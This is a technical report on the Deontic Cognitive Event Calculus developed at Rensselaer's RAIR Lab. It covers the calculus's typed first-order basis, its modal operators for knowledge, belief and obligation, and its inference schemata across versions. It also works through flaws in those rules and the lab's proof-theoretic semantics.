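# The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus and Its Automated Provers

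## The ideas the calculus is built from

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal logic for stating what agents believe, know, intend and ought to do as events unfold. "Deontic" refers to obligation, "cognitive" to mental states, and "event" to an older theory of change. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues developed DCEC at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab (RAIR Lab) of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, mainly to give robots and other autonomous systems a moral code that a computer can reason with. Automated provers, which are programs that search for proofs, take a description of a situation in DCEC and try to derive, for instance, that an act is forbidden. Nearly all the published evidence about the calculus comes from this lab.

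### First-order logic with types

The calculus is built on first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of much of computer science. First-order logic has names for things (Moe, the knife), function symbols for forming new names from old ones (*owner(knife)*), predicates for making claims about things (*Killer(Moe)*), and the words "not", "and", "or", "if", "for all" and "there exists". *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a small example of a proof. It assumes that Mary loves Tom and that, for all x and y, if x loves y then y loves x. The proof that Tom loves Mary begins by supposing that he does not. But the general rule, applied to Mary and Tom, implies that he does. This contradicts the supposition, so Tom loves Mary.

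This style of proof, in which one makes suppositions and later discharges them, is called natural deduction. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred it to resolution, a method common in automated provers, because they wanted human overseers to be able to read the proofs and considered resolution proofs impenetrable to almost everyone. In the usual notation, Γ is the set of formulas a proof starts from, Γ ⊢ φ means that φ can be proved from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it cannot.

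DCEC uses a typed version of this logic. Every name belongs to a type, or *sort*, and every predicate accepts only certain sorts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) compare this to a typed programming language in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Their sorts include Agent, Moment, Event and ActionType. An action type is abstract, like eating; combined with an agent, it makes an Action, such as Jack's eating. Action is a subtype of Event, so whatever is true of all events is also true of actions. A formula that applies a predicate to the wrong sort is ungrammatical rather than false, so provers don't consider it.

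### Events and what they change

The event calculus is a theory in first-order logic of when events happen and what they change. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986. It centres on *fluents*, facts that can hold at one time and not at another, such as a trolley being on track 1. It has four main predicates. *Holds(f, t)* means that fluent f holds at moment t, and *happens(e, t)* means that event e occurs at t. *Initiates(e, f, t)* means that e, occurring at t, makes f start to hold, and *terminates(e, f, t)* means that it makes f stop holding. The principle linking these predicates is that a fluent holds at a moment if some earlier event initiated it and no event in the meantime terminated it.

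Suppose that a trolley rolls onto track 1 at moment 0 and somebody throws a switch at moment 3. Throwing the switch terminates the fluent "the trolley is on track 1" and initiates "the trolley is on track 2". At moment 2 the trolley is still on track 1, because the event at moment 0 put it there and nothing has yet taken it off. By the same reasoning, it is on track 2 at moment 5. There is no need to write down the trolley's track at every moment, or to add that a bird passing at moment 2 left the trolley where it was. Having to state everything that events do not change is an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem. The event calculus avoids it by assuming by default that the listed events and effects are the only ones.

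Under that assumption, a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. If we add a second throw of the switch to the story at moment 4, sending the trolley back, the conclusion about moment 5 no longer follows. Such reasoning is called *non-monotonic*, and it differs from ordinary first-order logic, where new premises never remove old conclusions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that provability in DCEC is non-monotonic because the event calculus is part of it.

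The event calculus is also used outside Rensselaer. IBM's *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner* describes an open-source program from 2005 that solves event-calculus problems by turning them into satisfiability problems, and the program comes with 99 worked examples. DCEC uses the event calculus as its first-order core and adds sorts for agents and their actions, which the original lacks.

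### Why "knows" is not an ordinary predicate

Beliefs start and stop just as trolley positions do, so it is tempting to treat a belief as one more fluent: *belief(a, f)*, agent a believes f. The RAIR Lab considers this idea on its page about the calculus and rejects it. The event calculus is *extensional*, which among other things means that one may always replace a name by another name for the same thing. With trolleys the replacement is harmless. With beliefs and knowledge it is not, and the appendix to the paper by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord contains a five-line proof of the trouble. Let a be a detective, and read K as "knows":

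1. *K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))*. Given: the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. *¬K(a, Killer(Moe))*. Given: she does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. *Moe = owner(knife)*. Given: Moe is in fact the owner of the knife.
4. *K(a, Killer(Moe))*. From 1 and 3, putting one name for Moe in place of another.
5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The three givens describe an ordinary stage of an ordinary investigation, before anyone has traced the knife. All of them can be true at once. Yet if "knows" is a plain first-order predicate, they are inconsistent, and from an inconsistent set of premises classical logic allows a proof of anything whatever, including that any given act is permitted. (Strictly, a first-order predicate applies to things and not to claims, so *Killer(Moe)* has to serve here as a name for the claim that Moe is the killer. The substitution goes through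 all the same, since equal names put into the same function yield equal results.)

The proof rules out the direct approach, in which "knows" is one more predicate like "owns" and "loves", but not every first-order treatment of knowledge. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite their 2012 paper, in which they examined a series of stronger first-order encodings and found an inconsistency in each. The lab's page says cautiously that such schemes "all seem to fail". But IBM lists mental states among the subjects its event-calculus program can handle, and the 2017 paper describes a first-order method that works. It encodes the entire proof system for knowledge, rules included, as data for a first-order prover to manipulate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this method accurate but sometimes "excruciatingly slow".

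### Modal operators

DCEC solves this problem with a *modal operator*, a symbol that applies to a whole formula. *K(a, t, φ)* means that agent a knows at moment t that φ, where φ can be any formula of the language. The rule for exchanging equal names does not apply inside φ. Lines 1 to 3 of the detective's story are unchanged, but line 4 no longer follows, so the contradiction is gone.

An *intensional context* is a place in a sentence where replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false, and an intensional logic is one that has such contexts. By contrast, the truth of "if φ then ψ" depends only on the truth of its parts. As the RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* explains, it is true whenever φ is false, whatever ψ may be. Whether an agent knows φ does not depend only on whether φ is true, since an agent knows some truths and not others. "Intensional" should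 not be confused with "intentional". DCEC does have an operator for intending (I), but it is only one of several intensional operators, along with those for perceiving (P), believing (B), desiring (D), saying (S) and common knowledge (C). The operators can also be nested, so one can write that a knows that b believes something false.

Blocking the exchange everywhere would be too strict. If the detective learns that Moe owns the knife, she should be able to conclude that he is the killer. She then knows the identity itself, and she needs a rule by which an agent knows what she can prove from her knowledge. The RAIR Lab mentions such a rule as one a designer might want to include. An intensional logic therefore consists of a block on the exchange and *inference schemata*, rules that determine which inferences are still allowed. The lab's prover enforces the block by *shadowing*. Before it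 calls an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces every modal formula with an opaque symbol that contains no names to exchange.

### The logic of "ought"

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In *Introduction*, an overview of the field, McNamara and Prakken describe it as having begun as a special case of modal logic, and credit Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper with founding it as a discipline. The textbook version, standard deontic logic, has a single one-place operator, "it ought to be that P". Two of its axioms matter here. The first is that if it ought to be that P implies Q, and it ought to be that P, then it ought to be that Q. The second is that if it ought to be that P, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-P.

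Both look innocent. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they come to grief over duties that arise when someone has failed in another duty, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell his puzzle in a hospital:

1. It ought to be that Jones performs a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
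4. Jones does not operate.

The story is ordinary, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has happened. But by the first axiom, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The second axiom rules out having both obligations, so the axioms turn a consistent story into a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* presents the same puzzle with a broken promise and an apology. The problem has practical consequences for robots because they will work with people who neglect their duties, and a control system that falls into contradiction whenever somebody does so is useless.

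The one-place "ought" cannot express the circumstances in which a duty holds, so DCEC uses a *dyadic* operator, O(a, t, φ, χ): given φ, agent a ought at t to bring about χ. Jones then has a duty to tell the patient given that he operates, and a duty to keep quiet given that he does not. Only the second condition is true, so only the duty to keep quiet applies. The contradiction would still follow if the logic also allowed a step from "Jones ought to operate" to whatever he ought to do given that he operates, because the duty to tell would then apply as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their operator blocks the standard list of contradictions "and beyond". They cite a list published by Paul McNamara but do not go through its entries, so the claim depends on the rules that the calculus attaches to O.

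The dyadic operator fixes a second shortcoming of standard deontic logic, which doesn't represent agents or actions. For example, "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" doesn't specify which of two robots has to bring it.

### From provable permission to the calculus

The programme behind DCEC began with a logic of obligation and added a theory of events later. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello put a deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty into a proof system called Athena. The operator in Horty's logic means that a particular agent ought to see to it that something is the case. A year later the same three, all then at Rensselaer, turned this work into a general proposal in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. So that people could know in advance that a robot would behave ethically, they proposed letting robots perform only those actions that a prover can show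 to be permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

People first select an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian or of another kind, as the 2006 paper doesn't favour any. Logicians then formalize the code and add general truths, such as that "later than" is transitive, and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot must take only permissible actions and perform all its relevant obligations, subject to ties and conflicts. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot suspends its behaviour and humans take over. Bringsjord and colleagues defend the method mainly on grounds of trust. They argue that a proof gives a guarantee, whereas a robot that passes every test may still fail the next time.

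Their worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. One robot looks after a patient on life support and could disconnect her to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Of the four candidate codes, the first two are harshly utilitarian, and the second extends that harshness to the drug. The third obliges the second robot not to delay the drug, and the fourth adds an obligation on the first robot not to end life support. For each code, the question is whether the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm, is provable. It is provable only under the fourth code; the third has no rule about life support. However, the proof assumes that the robots fulfil their "stringent" obligations, meaning obligations that they are themselves obliged to have. It therefore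 shows that the fourth code is good enough for robots that comply, but ensuring compliance is left to the robots' engineering.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged three difficulties: humans who break the rules, as in Chisholm's puzzle; the speed of proof search, though they expected no application to need more than about four million formulas; and situations for which nobody can state an ethical code in plain language. A footnote adds that even the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human, needs a formula that ranges over all robots, all humans and all harmful states of affairs, which requires a more expressive logic than the paper presents.

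In *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) combined ideas from the event calculus with a logic of knowledge for several agents. They used the result to analyse the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. Their system covered events, causation, vision, belief and knowledge, but their abstract does not mention obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord credit this paper with introducing the family of cognitive event calculi to which DCEC belongs.

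The date when obligation was added to the family is harder to establish exactly, but about 2013 is a fair estimate. The RAIR Lab lists a formal specification of DCEC by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu under 2013, but the file name in that entry refers to the 2008 conference and seems to contain a date in April 2009. The evidence for 2014 is firmer. For the syntax and proof rules of DCEC, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a paper that Bringsjord and others published that year on akrasia, or weakness of will.

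The United States military has funded this work throughout its history. A grant from the Air Force Research Labs in Rome supported the 2006 paper. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research made a much larger award, $7.5 million according to Naval Technology, to a team from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale led by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts. The programme officer was Paul Bello, a co-author of the 2006 paper. Scheutz's group, the Tufts HRI Lab, describes the plan as a hierarchy of formal systems, with a fast first stage that only flags ethically charged situations and slower, more expressive logics above it. In the version in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, DCEC is the third of four layers.

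Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) illustrates the project with a robot medic that is taking urgent medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. He may bleed to death without traction, but traction will cause him intense pain, so the robot has to determine whether it may inflict that pain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 paper, which the Office of Naval Research also funded, is about dilemmas of this form, in which every good effect comes with a bad one.

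## The language and inference rules of the calculus

The RAIR Lab defines a logical system as a formal language, a set of inference schemata and a semantics. For DCEC, the language and schemata take up about a page in an appendix to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's March 2017 paper on double effect. The semantics is based on the schemata. The lab published other versions of the schemata between 2014 and 2018, and some of the differences affect what one can prove.

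### Sorts and event symbols

The 2017 grammar has the sorts already described (agents, moments, events, action types and actions) and adds fluents, formulas and objects in general. The function *action* forms actions, as in *action(jack, eating)*. Besides *holds*, *happens*, *initiates* and *terminates*, the grammar has three more symbols for events and time. *Initially(f)* means that fluent f holds at the start, *clipped(t1, f, t2)* means that some event between t1 and t2 terminates f, and *prior(t1, t2)* means that t1 comes before t2.

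The 2014 version comes from the lab's paper on akrasia, and the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* reprint it. It has an extra sort, Self, and a function, written with a star, that turns an agent into "that agent as itself". It also has a function for the payoff of an action. The 2017 grammar drops Self and the star function but still puts a star on the agent of an act. The formulas below omit the star, which matters mainly for the lab's work on self-consciousness.

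### The eight operators

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2018), in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced*, describe a scenario that can illustrate each operator. A software agent in a car (c) notices that the local store is unusually crowded, checks the weather, learns that a storm is coming and tells an agent in the home (h). The home agent works out that the owner, here called Jo (j), has not heard about the storm, and arranges for her to buy supplies on the way home.

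| Operator | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| P, perceives | At moment 1 the car agent sees that the store is crowded. | P(c, 1, crowded) |
| K, knows | At 3 the car agent knows that a storm is coming. | K(c, 3, storm) |
| B, believes | At 5 the home agent believes that Jo does not know about the storm. | B(h, 5, ¬K(j, 5, storm)) |
| C, common knowledge | At 0 it is common knowledge that a crowded store is unusual. | C(0, crowded → unusual) |
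| S, says | At 4 the car agent tells the home agent that a storm is coming. | S(c, h, 4, storm) |
| D, desires | At 5 Jo wants the house to have water at 9. | D(j, 5, holds(stocked(water), 9)) |
| I, intends | At 5 Jo intends to go shopping at 6. | I(j, 5, happens(action(j, shop), 6)) |
| O, ought | If something is unusual, the car agent ought at 1 to check the weather at 2. | O(c, 1, unusual, happens(action(c, check(weather)), 2)) |

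A proposition is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. S also has a shorter form, S(a, t, φ), for announcements to everybody. A prohibition is written as a duty not to act, with "not" before *happens* in the last argument of O. The 2014 grammar lacks this "not", so it can express duties to act but not prohibitions.

The printed grammar allows only an act or its omission as the last argument of the obligation operator O, but the lab's examples often put an outcome there. In the trolley problem of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the agent's duty is that two people not die. In the storm story, the home agent's duty is that the house have supplies. The difference matters when the inference rules derive actions from duties.

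### The rules

Here are the main schemata of March 2017, with the original numbering:

- **R_K**: from K(a, t1, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t1 ≤ t2, infer K(a, t2, φ).
- **R_B**: the same, with B in place of K.
- **R1**: C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)).
- **R2**: C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)).
- **R3**: from C(t, φ), infer K(a1, t1, … K(an, tn, φ) …), where no moment is earlier than t.
- **R4**: from K(a, t, φ), infer φ.
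- **R12**: from S(s, h, t, φ), infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)).
- **R13**: from I(a, t, happens(action(a, α), t′)), infer P(a, t, happens(action(a, α), t)).
- **R14**: from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

R_K and R_B each provide *closure* and *persistence*. Closure under R_K means that an agent who knows every formula in Γ also knows whatever Γ proves, and R_B does the same for belief. The detective needed closure to conclude that Moe is the killer. Persistence means that the conclusion holds at t1 and at every later moment.

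R1 derives knowledge from perception, and R2 derives belief from knowledge. Both rules are common knowledge, so agents can use them to reason about one another. Using R1 directly requires first taking it out of common knowledge with R3 and R4. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) shortens this by treating the steps from perception to knowledge and from knowledge to belief as derived rules. By R4, whatever an agent knows is true, so by R1, whatever an agent perceives is also true. If a robot's sensor reports an obstacle that is not there, the robot has not perceived an obstacle in the sense of P. If a designer translates every sensor reading into a P-formula, the robot's errors therefore follow from the theory as facts.

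R3 allows individual knowledge to be inferred from common knowledge, including nested knowledge of any depth, such as "a knows that b knows". No rule allows common knowledge to be inferred from the knowledge of particular agents, so anyone formalizing a scenario has to state its shared facts as premises. For example, *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, includes a premise making it common knowledge that a robot cannot speak after swallowing a "dumbing" pill.

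Under R12, a hearer always believes that the speaker believes what he says, so she never suspects a lie, though she need not believe the statement itself. The grammar includes desire, but the 2014 and March 2017 lists have no rule for it. Neither list has a rule for announcements to everybody.

There remain R5 to R10, which concern reasoning about what is common knowledge: modus ponens for knowledge, belief and common knowledge (R5 to R7), and some elementary laws of logic (R8 to R10). These contain two errors. (Unless a sentence credits a paper, the consequences worked out from here on are the report's own, not the lab's.)

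R10 should let one rewrite "if φ1 and φ2, then φ" as "if φ1, then if φ2, then φ". But both lists have ψ as the last letter, where it should be φ. With a single premise, the rule as printed makes (φ1 → φ) → (φ1 → ψ) common knowledge for any ψ. If φ1 and φ are the same provable formula, R3 and R4 then yield ψ, so the printed calculus proves every formula. This is plainly a misprint, and the lab's prover doesn't use this version of the rule, but anyone who builds a prover from the paper has to correct it.

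Under R5, if it is common knowledge that a knows φ1 → φ2 at t1, and a knows φ1 at t2, then a knows φ2 at t3, even if t3 is earlier than t1 or t2. For example, suppose it is common knowledge that a detective knows that Moe is the killer if he owns the knife, and at ten o'clock she learns that he owns it. R5 then implies that she knew at nine that he was the killer. R_K avoids this problem by requiring t1 ≤ t2.

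### What changed between versions

| | 2014 | March 2017 | October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of intention | acts | any formula | any formula |
| Objects of desire | that a fluent hold | that a fluent hold | any formula |
| Objects of duty | acts | acts and omissions | acts and omissions |
| Closure of belief | R11a, R11b | R_B | R_B |
| Equivalent conditions of a duty | R15 | no rule | none printed |
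| From intending at t to perceiving | at t, that the act happens at t | the same | at any later moment, that the intended thing is so |

The last column comes from *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017), which gives only some of the rules, so a rule missing from that column may still apply.

In 2014 the calculus had two limited rules for belief. R11a applies modus ponens to beliefs, so an agent who believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ. Under R11b, an agent who believes two things also believes their conjunction. R_B replaced both rules, so the 2017 numbering jumps from R10 to R12.

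Another slide in the 2019 lecture gives a slightly different version of R11a, in which the agent must believe φ but "φ implies ψ" only has to be true. This change makes the rule unusable, because in classical logic "φ implies ψ" is true whenever ψ is true, so an agent who believes anything would believe every truth. For example, the detective would believe that Moe is the killer before she had looked at the knife.

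R15 also allows one to swap φ and ψ in the condition of a duty if they are equivalent. Two statements are equivalent in the classical sense whenever both are true, so if it is raining and Moe owns the knife, a duty to carry an umbrella given that it is raining becomes a duty to carry one given that Moe owns the knife. To preserve the condition's meaning, R15 would have to require that the equivalence be provable without any facts about the situation. The March 2017 list does not include R15.

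Without R15, the 2017 list has no rule for deriving one obligation from another. R4 can extract an obligation from an agent's knowledge, but no rule corresponds to the two axioms of standard deontic logic that made Chisholm's story contradictory. This is how DCEC avoids the classic paradoxes. Two conflicting duties can both hold because nothing follows from them, at least until an agent recognizes them and R14 applies.

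### From a duty to an intention

The car agent's duty to check the weather shows how the rules work together. Let χ stand for *happens(action(c, check(weather)), 2)*. Bringsjord and colleagues list the premises in the 2018 paper but do not write out the proof. With their general formulas applied to particular moments, it runs as follows:

1. P(c, 1, crowded). Given.
2. B(c, 0, crowded → unusual). Given.
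3. O(c, 1, unusual, χ). Given: the duty exists.
4. B(c, 1, O(c, 1, unusual, χ)). Given: the agent believes that it has the duty.
5. K(c, 1, crowded). From 1, by R1.
6. B(c, 1, crowded). From 5, by R2.
7. B(c, 1, unusual). From 2 and 6, by R_B, which first carries the belief in 2 forward from moment 0 to moment 1.
8. K(c, 1, I(c, 1, χ)). From 7, 4 and 3, by R14.
9. I(c, 1, χ). From 8, by R4.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the intention to save the two people on the trolley track in the same way, starting from the agent's knowledge that it is in the trolley situation.

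Under R14, the agent only has to believe that the condition holds, so it would still intend to check the weather if it wrongly believed the store was crowded. The duty must be real as well as believed, so an agent that wrongly believes it has a duty gets no intention from this rule.

### From an intention to a deed

The storm story requires the car agent to check the weather, not merely intend to. Under R13, the only rule that leads from intentions towards acts, an agent that intends an act also perceives it. By R1 the agent then knows that the act happens, and by R4 the act does happen. It seems to follow that agents carry out every duty they recognize.

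The moments complicate this. In the lists of 2014 and March 2017, an agent that intends at t to act at t′ perceives at t that the act happens *at t*. The car agent intends at 1 to check the weather at 2, and the rules prove that it checks the weather at 1. A robot that intends at noon to give a patient medicine at six would provably give it at noon. In those versions, then, one can prove that agents fulfil the duties they recognize only where the duty is to act at once. (The 2014 version also needs a step from "the agent as itself" to the agent.)

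Govindarajulu and Bringsjord changed the rule in their October 2017 counterfactuals paper so that if t < t′ and a intends ψ at t, then a perceives ψ at t′. Now the car agent perceives at 3 that it checked the weather at 2, and the check happens at the right time. But under the same rule, an agent that intends at 1 to act at 10 perceives the act at 2, eight moments before it happens. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the model leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions, and Bringsjord and colleagues repeat this in 2018. Neither group considers how the limitation affects duties through R14, where its effects are larger.

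One of them concerns outcomes, since ψ can now be any formula. The home agent has a duty to see that the house has supplies in a storm. Once it believes that a storm is coming and that it has this duty, the rules imply that it intends the house to have supplies, that it later perceives that the house has them, and therefore that the house has them. In the story, the home agent has to find a plan that involves the car agent and Jo, but under these rules the conclusion follows without a plan or anyone buying supplies.

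Duties that an agent cannot fulfil are a worse problem, because they lead to contradiction. The 2018 paper has an axiom that an agent does not perform an action it cannot perform. Suppose the home agent has a duty to move a cup itself and recognizes the duty, but cannot move it because a dog has mangled its robot. The axiom implies that the agent does not move the cup, while R14 and the new R13 together imply that it does. Since the paper is about agents that recruit others for tasks beyond their own powers, it needs to describe this case.

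Chisholm's puzzle also recurs. Jones ought to operate, given that the patient needs it, but he does not. If Jones knows that the patient needs the operation and recognizes his duty, the rules imply that he operates, which contradicts the story. The dyadic operator keeps the story consistent only if Jones is unaware of his duty, but people often knowingly neglect their duties. For the same reason, the rule conflicts with cases of weakness of will, where an agent does one thing while believing that it ought to do another.

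One could drop R13. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, print a short fragment that includes R14 but not R13, though this does not show that they abandoned the rule. Without R13, however, no printed rule connects intentions with acts, and one could never prove that the car agent in the storm story checks the weather. A better repair would be a default rule, like those used in the event calculus, that agents do what they intend if they can and if nothing interferes. The conclusion that an agent acts would then no longer follow if the story includes a failure.

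### Agents who believe every consequence

Under R_B, agents are *logically omniscient*, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, however long the proof. For example, an agent who accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem of arithmetic. Standard logics of knowledge make the same idealization. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh write R_B with t1 < t2 instead of t1 ≤ t2, so an agent believes a conclusion a moment after its premises, but a single moment is still enough for a proof of any length.

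An agent who believes both φ and not-φ believes every formula in the language, since a contradiction implies everything. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because R_B carries beliefs forward and no rule removes them.

An agent watching the trolley sees somebody throw the switch at moment 3 and concludes that the trolley will be on track 2 at moment 5. At moment 4 it sees a second throw, which sends the trolley back, and concludes that the trolley will not be on track 2 at moment 5. The second throw removes the earlier conclusion in the event calculus, but not from the agent's beliefs, because R_B has already made that conclusion a belief, and beliefs persist. At moment 4 the agent therefore believes both predictions, and so believes everything, even though it has reasoned and perceived correctly. Revised predictions and corrected errors cause this problem, but ordinary change does not, because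 each fact carries its own moment, and "on track 1 at 2" does not conflict with "on track 2 at 5".

The same thing happens when one agent reasons about another's beliefs. Suppose a nurse tells a robot on Monday that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and on Tuesday corrects herself. By R12, the robot believes that on Monday the nurse believed the patient was allergic, and that on Tuesday she believed the patient was not. Since the robot can apply R_B to the nurse's beliefs, it concludes that on Tuesday she held both beliefs, and therefore that she believes every proposition.

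With the new R13, an agent's contradictory beliefs can also make the theory itself contradictory. For example, Jones may have the two conditional duties from Chisholm's puzzle, to tell the patient if he operates and not to tell him if he doesn't. If a revised prediction makes his beliefs contradictory, he believes that both conditions hold and correctly believes that he has both duties. R14 then gives him the intention to tell the patient and the intention not to. By R13, R1 and R4, he both tells the patient and does not, and from this contradiction a prover could derive that any act is obligatory or forbidden. The March 2017 form of R13 blocks this particular route because it applies to acts and not to omissions.

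The lab defends closure as an idealization. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede in the double-effect paper that normal humans do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs, but argue that the rules fit more deliberate agents, such as organizations and strategic actors. In October 2017 they added nations to the list. This is a reasonable defence of closure alone, since an organization with time and staff can work out much of what follows from its commitments. It does not help with contradictions, because large organizations routinely hold inconsistent records without inferring arbitrary conclusions from them. It also does not cover persistence, because nations and companies change their minds.

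In the robot paper, Bringsjord and colleagues took a simpler approach, giving their robots modus ponens and a form of modus tollens for knowledge as explicit premises. They remarked that sophisticated agents do not construct proofs from scratch and would need ready-made proof methods. This remark concerns the effort of reasoning. Beliefs that an agent cannot give up are a separate problem, and graded beliefs, which the lab developed later, offer one approach to it.

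Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also mention that some dialects limit how deeply operators can nest (an example of nesting is "a believes that b believes that c believes"). Such a limit makes agents more realistic in one respect, since people lose track after a few levels, and it reduces the number of formulas a prover must consider. A limit of one level would block the robot's reasoning about the nurse. The trolley agent's two predictions about track 2 would still conflict, because that agent has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs.

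## Defining meaning by proof instead of possible worlds

DCEC's schemata specify what a prover may derive about knowledge, duty and intention. Logicians usually also want a *semantics*, a definition of the conditions under which each formula is true. For modal operators, the standard choice is possible-worlds semantics, which the RAIR Lab rejects.

### Truth in every world

Possible-worlds semantics took its standard form in Saul Kripke's work around 1960. A model consists of a set of worlds, a specification of what is true at each, and an *accessibility relation* for each agent. This relation links each world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there. Agent a knows φ at a world if φ is true at every world accessible to a from that world.

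A model with two possible worlds makes the detective's story consistent. In world 1, the real one, Moe owns the knife and is the killer. In world 2, Larry owns the knife and is the killer. The detective cannot tell which world she is in, so both are accessible to her. She knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, because this is true in both worlds. She does not know that Moe is the killer, because this is false in world 2. Moe owns the knife in world 1, so all three givens of her story are true there, although they contradict each other when "knows" is treated as a plain predicate. "Moe" and "the owner of the knife" cannot be exchanged in statements about what she knows, because they refer to the same man in world 1 but to different men in world 2.

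Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff introduced in 1991 for designing software agents, represent each agent's beliefs, desires and intentions with three separate accessibility relations between possible worlds. Principles that connect these attitudes become conditions on the relations. For example, a designer can rule out agents that desire what they believe to be false by requiring that at least one world be accessible for both desire and belief. If an agent desired φ and believed not-φ, both φ and not-φ would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

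Models also give logicians a standard for judging a set of rules. The rules are *sound* if they derive only what is true in every model of the premises, and *complete* if they derive all of it. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) contains a completeness result for a logic of conjecture, which shows that any modal formula the rules cannot derive fails at some world of a particular model. With such a result, one can show that a conclusion does not follow by producing a counterexample. Patrick Hayes, a pioneer of commonsense reasoning in AI, wrote in 1985 that the ability to interpret axioms in a possible world was "so useful that I cannot imagine proceeding without it". The lab quotes him in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* as representing the view it opposes.

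### Rules in place of worlds

The RAIR Lab turns a logical system into a cognitive calculus, the family to which DCEC belongs, by adding modal operators for mental verbs and a notation for provability. It then removes the semantics and restates any part worth keeping as inference schemata. Govindarajulu and colleagues write that specifying the semantics "then reduces to specifying inference schemata". On this view, the meaning of "knows" is the set of inferences that R_K, R1, R4 and the other rules allow with the operator K.

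This approach, *proof-theoretic semantics*, goes back to Gerhard Gentzen's work on natural deduction in 1935. Gentzen gave each logical word rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. For "and", the introduction rule lets one infer "φ and ψ" from φ and ψ, and the elimination rules let one infer either part from "φ and ψ". He remarked that the introduction rules serve as definitions, so to speak, and that the elimination rules are consequences of them. Dag Prawitz developed the idea in the early 1970s. In 2010 Nissim Francez and Roy Dyckhoff applied it to a fragment of English, explaining words such as "every" and "some" by rules for reasoning with the sentences that contain them. The lab cites all four researchers.

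DCEC extends the idea of defining meaning by proof. In the double-effect paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord keep the standard semantics for the first-order part of the calculus and define only the modal operators by "arbitrary computations over proofs". Gentzen's rules depend on the form of the premises and the conclusion, while the lab's definitions may also depend on which proofs exist and how long they are. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, for example, an agent should believe φ if φ is provable in fewer than k steps. In the work on virtue, one set of formulas generalizes another if the first proves every member of the second. The operator for "means" in the double-effect paper depends on whether a conclusion can still be proved after certain premises are removed.

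The published schemata do not closely fit Gentzen's pattern of introduction and elimination rules. No schema produces a duty or an utterance, except by inferring it from something an agent already knows, so those have to enter as premises. Desire has no schema in the early lists, so by the lab's own standard it has no meaning there. The meaning of "intends" changed when the lab revised R13 between March and October 2017.

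### Why the lab rejects worlds

In *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) accept possible worlds for necessity and possibility but give two reasons for avoiding them elsewhere. They consider possible worlds cognitively unrealistic, and they argue that knowledge requires a justification, which is difficult to represent with possible worlds.

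The first complaint presumably concerns logical omniscience. A logical truth holds at every world, so everybody knows it. But DCEC's agents are logically omniscient too. The schema with a limit of k steps would avoid this, but it is not in the published lists. Logicians who use possible worlds also have remedies. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) extends the usual models with components sensitive to the problem an intention addresses, and proves that the resulting logic is sound and complete.

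*A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) treats knowledge and justification in one system. Like DCEC's rules, its rules block substituting one name for another inside statements of either. Its completeness proof builds a model out of sets of formulas. Justification can be represented with worlds, though doing so may be hard.

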